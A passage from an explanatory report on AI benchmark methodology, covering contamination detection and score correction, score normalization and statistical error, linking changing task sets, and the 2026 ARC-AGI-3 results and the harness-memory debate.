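Other methods examine the model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and unusually high probabilities for the exact text of a question suggest that the model has seen it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several such methods on pairs of models that differed only in whether researchers had added test questions to the training data.

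Given one leaked question and one clean one, the methods rated the leaked question as more suspicious only 52% to 56% of the time when it had appeared once, which is little better than chance. When it had appeared 64 or 256 times, they were right at least 98% of the time.

Wei and colleagues also want to correct scores after a leak. They propose that developers deliberately add a few test questions to their training data and record which ones. These known leaks show how strongly a given level of suspicion indicates that a question has leaked. Testers can then estimate what the score would have been without contamination:

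Corrected score = (1/n) × Σ [cᵢ × qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ]

Here n is the number of questions, cᵢ is the estimated probability that question i leaked, and qᵢ is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly without the leak. The value of yᵢ is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gets a question right, but the question has an 80% chance of having leaked and the model had only a 30% chance of solving it without the leak. The question then counts as 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 instead of 1.

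Dropping questions suspected of having leaked would be easier, but it works only if leaks are unrelated to difficulty. If the hardest questions leaked, removing them would leave an easier test, and the score would still be too high.

Ten known leaks were enough to calibrate the simplest detection methods, so the procedure takes little effort. But only a developer can add questions to its own training data, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to cooperate. The method also doesn't correct for soft contamination. Wei and colleagues treat any improvement on questions that did not leak as real generalization, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on some of a benchmark's questions, or disguised versions of them, could raise scores on the rest by more than 20 points.

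### Secrecy and independent checking

The best argument for publishing tasks is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. OpenAI's engineers could read SWE-Bench Pro's public problems, which allowed them to find faults in about 30% of them. A badly designed level in ARC-AGI-3 was discovered only after people and programs had submitted nearly a million results on the public games. Secret tasks probably contain similar faults, but far fewer people can find them.

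Outsiders also have to trust whoever runs a secret test. ARC Prize has accepted donations from five AI laboratories, the kind of organization it evaluates. That doesn't mean its scores are biased, but outsiders can't check for bias by repeating a test on the hidden tasks.

The best argument for keeping tasks secret is that repeating a test is of little use if publishing it has changed what it measures. Anyone can rerun MBPP and get much the same score, but it is hard to tell how much of that score comes from the model's practice on equivalent exercises. If the aim is to measure how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, a result that outsiders can't fully check is still better than one that measures something else.

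ARC Prize tries to make up for the secrecy by opening most of its process to inspection. It publishes its testing software and the names of its donors, and it doesn't give sponsors privileged access to the hidden tasks. It also has a panel of outside academics. ARC Prize first said the panel would audit its testing, but its current policy describes a high-level review that doesn't cover every result. Such a review can catch an unfair procedure but is unlikely to reveal that a puzzle is faulty.

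Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can use but can't learn from. When a language model reads a question, it converts the words into a large set of numbers, which it then uses to produce an answer. Test makers would publish these numbers instead of the words. A model could still answer the question, but standard training methods wouldn't work because they require the original text. The numbers fit only the model that produced them, so testers would have to translate them for other models, and translation errors could distort scores. More fundamentally, a model that can answer a question from these numbers might also be able to repeat the question's words if asked.

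A simpler compromise would be for the maintainers to publish a digital fingerprint of the hidden tasks when testing starts and the tasks themselves after their last use. Outsiders could then look for faults, repeat the scoring and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the tasks. The maintainers would need replacements ready by then, since developers could start training on the published tasks immediately.

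## Scoring models when the tasks keep changing

In a renewed test, one game may award thousands of points and another only ten, and two models tested a month apart may have been given entirely different tasks. Testers therefore need a common unit for scores and a way to link each batch of tasks to the next.

### Scores relative to the median person

Ying and colleagues put the AI GameStore games on one scale by dividing a model's score by the median score of the people who played the same game:

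Normalized score = 100 × (model's score / human median), held between 1 and 10,000

A model that matches the median player gets 100. The overall score is the geometric mean, which multiplies the results of n games together and takes the nth root. Suppose a model's results on three games are 0, 50 and 200. The rule raises the 0 to 1, so the overall score is:

(1 × 50 × 200)^(1/3) ≈ 21.5

Ying and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few very high scores can distort an ordinary mean. A model that scores 0, 50 and 200 in three games has an ordinary mean of 83.3, which makes it look nearly as good as a person even though it scored nothing in one game. If a model found a way to collect endless points in one of 100 games and scored nothing in the other 99, its ordinary mean would be about 100, the same as the median player's, but its geometric mean would be 1.1.

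Without the floor of 1, a single 0 would make the product 0. But the choice of 1 is arbitrary and affects the result. In the three-game example, a floor of 0.1 would give an overall score of 10, and a floor of 10 would give 46. The effect grows with the share of games a model fails. If a model scored 8.3 overall and 0 on 35% of the games, lowering the floor to 0.1 would cut its overall score to 3.7. The models' scores of about 8% of the human median therefore depend partly on the floor. It would help to report the share of games at the floor next to the overall score.

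The medians for each game also don't show what a typical person would score overall. Someone who matched the median on 90% of the games and scored zero on the rest would get 63 rather than 100.

### Counting actions

The ARC-AGI-3 games don't award points, so the foundation counts actions instead. For each level a model completes, its score is:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a baseline of 10 actions, where a model that takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Without the squaring, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives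 the maximum as 115%.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level's number as its weight, because the early levels are meant to be easy. Suppose a game has six levels. A model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and gets stuck on level 5. Its score is:

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 23%

A rule that counted only completed levels would give it 67%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/21 or 48%, no matter how efficient the play is. The total is the unweighted mean across games, which works well enough because no game can score above 100%.

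To set the human baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the median, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize used the second-best player until April 14, 2026, and capped the score for each level at 100%. It says it changed the method because the old baseline could depend on a lucky guess, and because a player who beat that baseline easily on every level but one still couldn't score 100%.

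The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but the models of that time completed very few levels. It can matter much more for a strong model. If the second-best person took 20 actions and the median person took 30, the score of a model that took 30 would rise from 44% to 100% on that level.

Even with the easier baseline, a score of 100% is well above what the average tester achieved, because testers who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. In the public game ft09, four of ten testers completed all six levels, and two completed none. Given the levels they reached, the ten testers could not have averaged more than 46%, however few actions they took.

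Forum user momom2 points out another weakness: the baseline may be close to perfect play in some games and far from it in others. Suppose two levels each need at least 20 actions, and the median person takes 22 on one and 60 on the other. A model that takes 40 actions on each scores 30% on the first and the maximum on the second, although it played equally well on both. The foundation could reduce this problem by also reporting how far people and models were from the shortest known solution.

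### How much depends on the draw

A score on a set of sampled tasks is only an estimate of how well the model would do across the whole task space. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define this target as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. If the tasks are independent and a model either passes or fails each one, the 95% margin of error is:

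Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the model's true success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the margin is 9.8 points, so fresh sets of 100 tasks would usually give scores between 40% and 60%. If two such models take different sets, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 14 points, so a 10-point lead could easily be luck.

Comparing two models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because an easy set then raises both scores. *HumanEval*, an old set of programming exercises, has 164 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of the difference between two models on a test of that size at about 6 points if they answer different questions and 4 points if they answer the same ones. The error falls to 1 or 2 points if each model also answers every question many times and the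 tester averages the results.

To choose the number of tasks in advance, a tester can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin and δ is the accepted chance of a larger error. A margin of 5 points with 95% confidence requires ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740 tasks. The earlier formula gives only about 385. Hoeffding's inequality requires more tasks because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, so it also covers tests that give partial credit. Under either formula, halving the margin requires four times as many tasks.

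*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual formula can also fail badly on small tests. If a model passes 20 out of 20 tasks, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 about 5% of the time. The AI GameStore results show how misleading a small sample can be, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the ten public games but third on all 100. GPT-5.2's 95% interval ran from 2.7 to 16.2 on the ten games and from 5.9 to 11.3 on the full set.

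### Why a thousand generated tasks may count as sixty

These formulas assume that, once we know a model's overall success rate, its result on one task doesn't help predict its result on another. Tasks from one generator break this assumption. If a program makes 50 mazes from the same template, a model will probably solve most of them or fail most of them, depending on whether it has worked out the template.

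Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of tasks:

Effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective number of tasks is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same template. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, 50 from each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.3. The effective number is then 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with 3 points for 1,000 independent tasks. Making more tasks from the same templates hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Doubling the number of templates would double that limit.

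When testers don't know ρ, they can estimate the error by resampling. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, recommends drawing whole groups of related tasks instead of single tasks. In the example, a program would draw 20 templates at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score from all their tasks. Repeating this thousands of times gives a spread of scores, which is used to estimate the error. Repeated attempts at the same task can be grouped in the same way, since running 100 tasks five times does not provide 500 independent tasks.

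Model rankings can look more exact than they are. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and found that many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small for the tests to detect reliably.

### Linking one batch to the next

More tasks reduce the effect of luck but don't correct for a change in difficulty, which can be large. On Terminal-Bench, the set of jobs that agents do by typing commands, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to the benchmark's team.

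The most direct solution is to run the old models on the new tasks. This needs few assumptions, but it costs money each time, and companies sometimes withdraw old models. It is tempting to rerun a few models and convert everyone else's scores with a formula. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version 2.1, and found that this line fitted the results best:

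Score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above its predicted score, and the two weakest agents scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely solve hard tasks. A conversion formula can therefore show roughly how a group of scores would move, but it is a poor substitute for testing a particular model.

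Another method is to keep some tasks in both batches. If 30 tasks appear in both, testers can compare last month's model with this month's on those 30, though the margin of error is wide. They can make better use of the shared tasks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, which *Messier* (2026) uses to compare agents across benchmarks, is:

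P = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. Only the differences between these values matter, so testers can set the difficulty of the shared tasks to 0.

Suppose model A took last month's batch and model B took this month's. Half the tasks in each batch were shared. A solved 50% of the shared tasks and 73% of the rest, and B solved 73% of the shared tasks and 50% of the rest. Both have a total of about 62%. But their results on the shared tasks give A an ability of 0 and B an ability of 1, and the other results then give the old tasks a difficulty of −1 and the new ones a difficulty of 1. The formula can now fill in the results that nobody measured:

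| Model | Old tasks (β = −1) | Shared tasks (β = 0) | New tasks (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 27% (predicted) |
| B (θ = 1) | 88% (predicted) | 73% | 50% |

B is clearly better, and its total is the same as A's only because it took a harder test.

The method depends heavily on the shared tasks. If they leaked before B's test, B would look too able and the new tasks would look too hard, and the error would carry over into later batches. The shared tasks should also stay equally difficult relative to other tasks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared test questions across languages by using the quarter whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as fixed points. Testers could similarly choose tasks whose ranking varies little between families of models.

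The Rasch model also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Dhar and colleagues explain that this can be wrong because two systems with the same average may fail on different tasks, one on the trivial ones and the other on the hardest. A model trained heavily on programming, for instance, may do better on programming tasks than its results elsewhere predict. More detailed versions of the theory also estimate how sharply each task separates strong models from weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that this can reduce the influence of tasks whose reference answers are wrong, because strong models do no better on them than weak ones.

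*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* also selects tasks to suit each model's ability. A common scale lets testers compare models that took different tasks, which would be useful for Chollet's idea of a teacher program that fits its tasks to each student. But testers can place a task on the scale only after several models have attempted it, and by then it is no longer completely fresh. They also can't determine the ability of a model that solves every task, since any sufficiently high ability would explain that result.

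Researchers can link whole benchmarks in the same way, using the scores of models tested on several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, does this to track progress over periods longer than any one benchmark lasts. Epoch AI uses this approach in its Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI can then drop a saturated benchmark and add a harder one without starting a new scale.

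### Terminal-Bench's numbered versions

Terminal-Bench now changes often enough to need such links. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists its main versions:

| Version | Released | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 20 revised |

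Since version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team has numbered versions according to how changes affect old results. It raises the first number when it changes the tasks or the resources available to agents, and models then have to take the test again. It raises the second when only the grading changes. In that case it can regrade existing work, because it saves the files each agent produces and checks them on a separate system. It raises the third for changes such as corrected documentation, which leave old results valid.

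This arrangement is sensible because it avoids paying for new runs when only the grading was wrong, but it doesn't make scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 comparable. Two of the eight tasks were removed because every recent model in the comparison solved them in all five attempts. If a model solved 30 of 74 tasks, removing two of those 30 would lower its score from 40.5% to 38.9%, although the model hadn't changed.

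More than 40 unrevised tasks appear in both versions and could serve as shared tasks. But version 4.0 also gives agents eight hours for every task, so even these may have become easier for slow agents. Changing the tasks and the time limits in separate releases, and running a few models on each release, would show how much each change affected scores.

### Fair limits for people and models

Models are also hard to compare with people because the two may work under different limits. The AI GameStore gives both the same game time but pauses the games while a model is computing. ARC Prize limited people to 30 minutes per game, but it limits models to five times the human median number of actions on each level.

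*ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect of this cutoff negligible, since a model that needed more than five times as many actions would get less than 4% of the credit for the level. That seems to overlook the later levels. A model that took a long time to understand level 2 might have played the remaining levels well, but the cutoff stops it from reaching them.

The fair limit depends on the claim. Equal experience, measured in actions or game time, suits a claim about how efficiently a model learns. ARC Prize's rule doesn't count thinking, so a model may reason for an hour before each move. Equal real time suits a claim about work in which the situation changes while the model thinks, such as driving. For other work, a tight time limit can hide what a model can do, as it did on Terminal-Bench.

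Models and people should also be compared on the same number of attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Comparing that figure with one person's single attempt, which is what each ARC-AGI-3 tester had, would be misleading. A closer comparison is the chance that at least one of ten people solves the task, although ten people probably differ from each other more than ten runs of one model do.

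ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses, while GPT-6 Astra's run on the semi-private games cost about $475 per game, 37 times as much. The foundation also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. But a model's price covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity, so wages are the fairer comparison for anyone deciding whether to use a person or a model.

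People and models should also have the same information, tools and incentives. ARC Prize gave both the same prompt and told both which actions were available. Its testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so a model that can write its own programs during a game plays under easier conditions. The testers earned a bonus for finishing a game but nothing for finishing it in fewer actions. People who knew that every action counted might set a tougher baseline.

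Testers could publish results at several budgets, since no single budget suits every comparison. A chart could show scores at $10, $100 and $1,000 per game, with the human result marked at what people were paid, so that readers can pick the comparison they need.

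## What recent scores on new tasks show

The ARC tests provide the longest record of how well unfamiliar tasks stay difficult as AI improves. Chollet and his colleagues have released three versions since 2019, each of which scores AI systems on hidden tasks. The first version stayed difficult for about five years, the second for a little over one year and the third for about five months.

### The two sets of puzzles

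Early language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Specialized programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5% by training further during the test. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

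*ARC-AGI-3* attributes the change to models that reason at length before answering. Earlier language models relied on patterns in their training data, and more data didn't help much with puzzles that each had their own rule. New puzzles therefore kept the test hard only while language models couldn't adapt well to new problems.

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format as ARC-AGI-1. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%. A system from Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

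The intervals shrank partly for reasons other than test design. By 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reporting ARC scores for their new models, so each had a reason to do well. AI was also improving quickly in general. Even so, ARC-AGI-3 lasted for less time than ARC-AGI-2, although it changed the format far more.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Event* (2026) put the best AI score on the new games at 0.26%. The later records come from ARC Prize's list of results:

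| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Best model at launch | 0.26% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The September jump was partly due to a change of harness, the software that shows the games to a model and stores its notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that gave it a better memory.

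By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, so the test hardly distinguished between them. Other developers' models still did poorly on the games. For example, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with the better memory and its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people. Before launch, the foundation expected that even a model that could finish a game might need far more exploration than a person, which is still true of brute-force programs.

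However, the human testers had no reason to use fewer actions, and the score doesn't count thinking time. Astra therefore needed less experience of the games than people did, which matters most under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but it didn't necessarily need less thinking.

The official score doesn't show most of this lead because credit for a level is capped at 115%. A player reaches that cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. A later model that needed half as many actions as Astra would get almost no extra credit, so the foundation would have to publish the action counts to show further progress.

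### Mistakes of the earlier models

The low scores of early 2026 came with detailed records of what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded runs by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

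The most common mistake was to identify what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that rotated a container by its fourth move, and the one that dipped it in paint by its sixth. But it never formed a plan to reproduce the target picture by rotating the container and then dipping it.

The models also mistook unfamiliar objects for parts of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, then wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated the symbol-matching game ls20 as the brick-breaking game Breakout.

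Models sometimes finished a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept to a version of that theory and never recovered.

Opus also tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept reopening the question. In one game, GPT-5.5's theory changed from Tetris to Frogger to the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize treated this as a weakness of the model, but it may also have been partly a memory problem, because the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Forgetting explains less about Opus in ka59, where a false belief persisted.

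### What a model can remember between moves

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next except the text it receives again. Each move in ARC-AGI-3 is a new request, so the harness largely determines what information from earlier moves the model has available. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists harness choices that the benchmark doesn't specify, including whether to show the game as an image or as numbers, what to keep in memory, and which tools to provide.

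ARC Prize's standard harness sends the model the earlier screens and its own visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It prompts the model to write down anything it may need later. When the text exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit. A model that wrote nothing useful in its replies could therefore lose all record of the first level before finishing the second.

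The other setup, called the provider adapter, uses memory features that a model's developer offers to all its customers. For GPT-6 Astra, these features keep the private reasoning from earlier moves and replace old turns with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

The dispute over these setups began in July, before the adapter scores existed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes being puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. Its staff watched the model spend a long time on every move, apparently working out the game afresh each time. When they ran it with retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

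The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored a few days earlier. The comparison isn't sound, because OpenAI used the public games and Opus 5's score came from the semi-private ones, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse. If the two settings had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion, that score would have been only about 22%.

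OpenAI also estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with a human score of 100% therefore greatly overstates the gap between it and an ordinary player.

### The argument over a fair setup

Chollet replied to OpenAI that developers should not use a harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but that they may use general settings any customer can switch on. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if each company uses different settings, but thought it tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

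ARC Prize now publishes both scores for new models, and the table shows how far apart they can be. The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's analysis. The others come from Faisal, except the adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's list. That list doesn't name the harness, but the score is presumably from the adapter setup.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
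|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The top-ranked model depends on the harness, with Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra first with the adapter. Companies can choose which score to advertise. OpenAI highlighted the 99.9% in its announcement, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

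The case for the standard harness is that it gives every model the same conditions and makes each one choose what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to win that way, which is reasonable because choosing what to record is a useful skill. GPT-6 Astra does it with a shorthand it invents for each game. For example, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records the next changes to two colored mechanisms.

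However, the human testers kept their ordinary memories. A person playing under roughly the standard conditions would have a recording of the last few dozen moves and some brief notes, but would not remember why they had made any of those moves. Few customers would run a model that way on a long job. The adapter score therefore seems the better estimate of what a model can do in practice, and the standard score a better test of how well it keeps notes under pressure. The adapter was also cheaper for GPT-6 Astra. The 99.9% run with it cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% run without it cost about $26,000.

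### Which part of the memory matters

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the parts of the gap. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, the adapter beat the standard harness by 63 points. Lencevicius then changed the memory features one at a time:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
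| Dropped (standard harness) | Yes | No | 0% |
| Summarized | No | No | 43% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarized (provider adapter) | No | Yes | 100% |

Summaries and notes together accounted for most of the gain, even though the model never got its private reasoning back. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore largely substitute for each other. But the model played each game only once in each setup, so a single lucky or unlucky run could change these shares a lot.

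GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support the same conclusion. With reasoning set to "none", there should have been little or no private reasoning to keep, but the adapter still raised the model's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. In the standard harness, the model oddly did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none, possibly because a model that can't reason privately works things out in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

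Lencevicius also built a simple memory test in which an agent sees a fact and later needs it to choose among ten options. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna always succeeded when it had the full history. When the harness dropped old turns, the model still always succeeded if it could look the fact up again, but otherwise scored 7.5%, about the same as guessing. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern. This experiment used 200 versions of each task, so it is much firmer evidence than the four games.

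Adding the standard harness's invitation to take notes raised GPT-6 Luna's score on the lost facts only to 28.5%. The model used the needed fact every time it had written it down, but it had done that in only 21.5% of cases. It had difficulty predicting which facts it would need. In an ARC game, much of what a player needs is a conclusion drawn from earlier moves, such as what a key does when two objects touch. If the model doesn't write that conclusion down, it may have to use more actions to rediscover it, which also lowers its score.

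### Harnesses made for the games

Other developers did more than save memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which agents write a simulation of each game in Python and keep shared notes. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. The older GPT-5.5 reached 50.2% in a similar setup, although its official score on the semi-private games was below 1%.

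Zeng and colleagues had a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. In July, they reported about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. This figure is somewhat inflated because they used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

These systems use models that existed before the September jump, without retraining. They show that the models of mid-2026 could already reason well enough to solve most of the public games if they had somewhere to store and test ideas. But the developers could study those games while designing the harnesses. Under Chollet's standard, which treats developers as part of the system, some of the skill may be theirs. This is why Chollet has a rule against harnesses made for the benchmark.

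ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that gives a model its complete history and lets it search and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against the screen. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

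### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competitions on December 4. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and took the competition's first grand prize. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the top entry would have received that prize even with a score below 85%, because the foundation is retiring the puzzle contest.

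Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a lower score, 72.56%. The contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Entries had to run offline, so they couldn't use the leading commercial models. The version of Tufa's system that won a prize in June, called The Duck, used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. According to ARC Prize, The Duck plays by writing and running Python, and the team found that hand-made tools made it perform worse.

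Much like the standard harness, the Duck deletes its oldest messages. But Lencevicius notes that it carries forward a structured description of the game's world, its goal, the effects of actions and any open questions. This fits the finding that a model doesn't need most of the record if it keeps the right conclusions.

Because the private games stay offline, the 72.56% score is good evidence that a system can win unfamiliar games without a leak. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because teams had months to tune their systems on the public games. Across the two contests, 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions, so luck and feedback from the ranking may also have helped the winners a little.

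### Togelius and colleagues on unfamiliar games

Early in 2026, when scores were still low, Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that AI can't learn an unfamiliar video game as people do. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarizes their paper. Systems that learn by trial and error need millions of simulated games or more, and can fail if the colors or positions on the screen change. Planning programs, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models can play known games only with elaborate software built for each game, and they do badly at new ones.

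Togelius and colleagues attribute the last problem to training data. Language models are trained on text and few sequences of game positions and actions, so they lack the experience that games require. Togelius and colleagues thought that fixing this would probably take entirely new designs and ways of learning. In a related interview, NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius said that language models "fail" on an updated game benchmark.

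Later results show that language models can play short, turn-based games they haven't seen, contrary to an earlier claim. The results also weaken the claim that success in these games requires software built for each one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the standard harness, which has no tools and nothing specific to any game. Developers publish little about the newest models, so it is hard to say whether they count as new designs, but their predecessors could already win most of the public games with better supporting software.

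The lack of a ready-made simulator has also proved less of an obstacle than Togelius and colleagues suggest, because a model can write one while it plays. They described programming as a kind of game that AI has effectively mastered, and the harnesses that write code use this skill by turning an unfamiliar game into a programming problem. The method suits ARC's games, which are small and always respond to the same moves in the same way, and would be much harder to use in a large game with chance and many other players.

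The paper's standard is an AI that learns a new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. ARC-AGI-3 is still far short of that standard, because the foundation designed its games to take a person about 20 minutes at most. OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's victory in a daily challenge of Slay the Spire 2, a longer game released after the model's training cutoff. But the game's predecessor is well known, so the model may have started with a good idea of how to play.

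### Three explanations for the rise

Scores on the hidden games may have risen because models became better at adapting to new tasks, because they learned the format, or because the early scores mainly measured memory handling. Each probably explains part of the rise.

The memory explanation has the clearest experimental support. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked in July whether the low scores would matter little once models had better memory. OpenAI's experiment, the gaps between the two harnesses and Lencevicius's tests show that a model can fail because it has lost what it learned. The scores below 10% therefore understated what models could do, perhaps by a lot.

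But memory can't explain the whole rise, so something in the models must also have changed. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%. About five weeks after OpenAI published that result, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with similar features. The public and semi-private games differ, but not enough to account for a gap of nearly 60 points. Scores in the standard harness also rose, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

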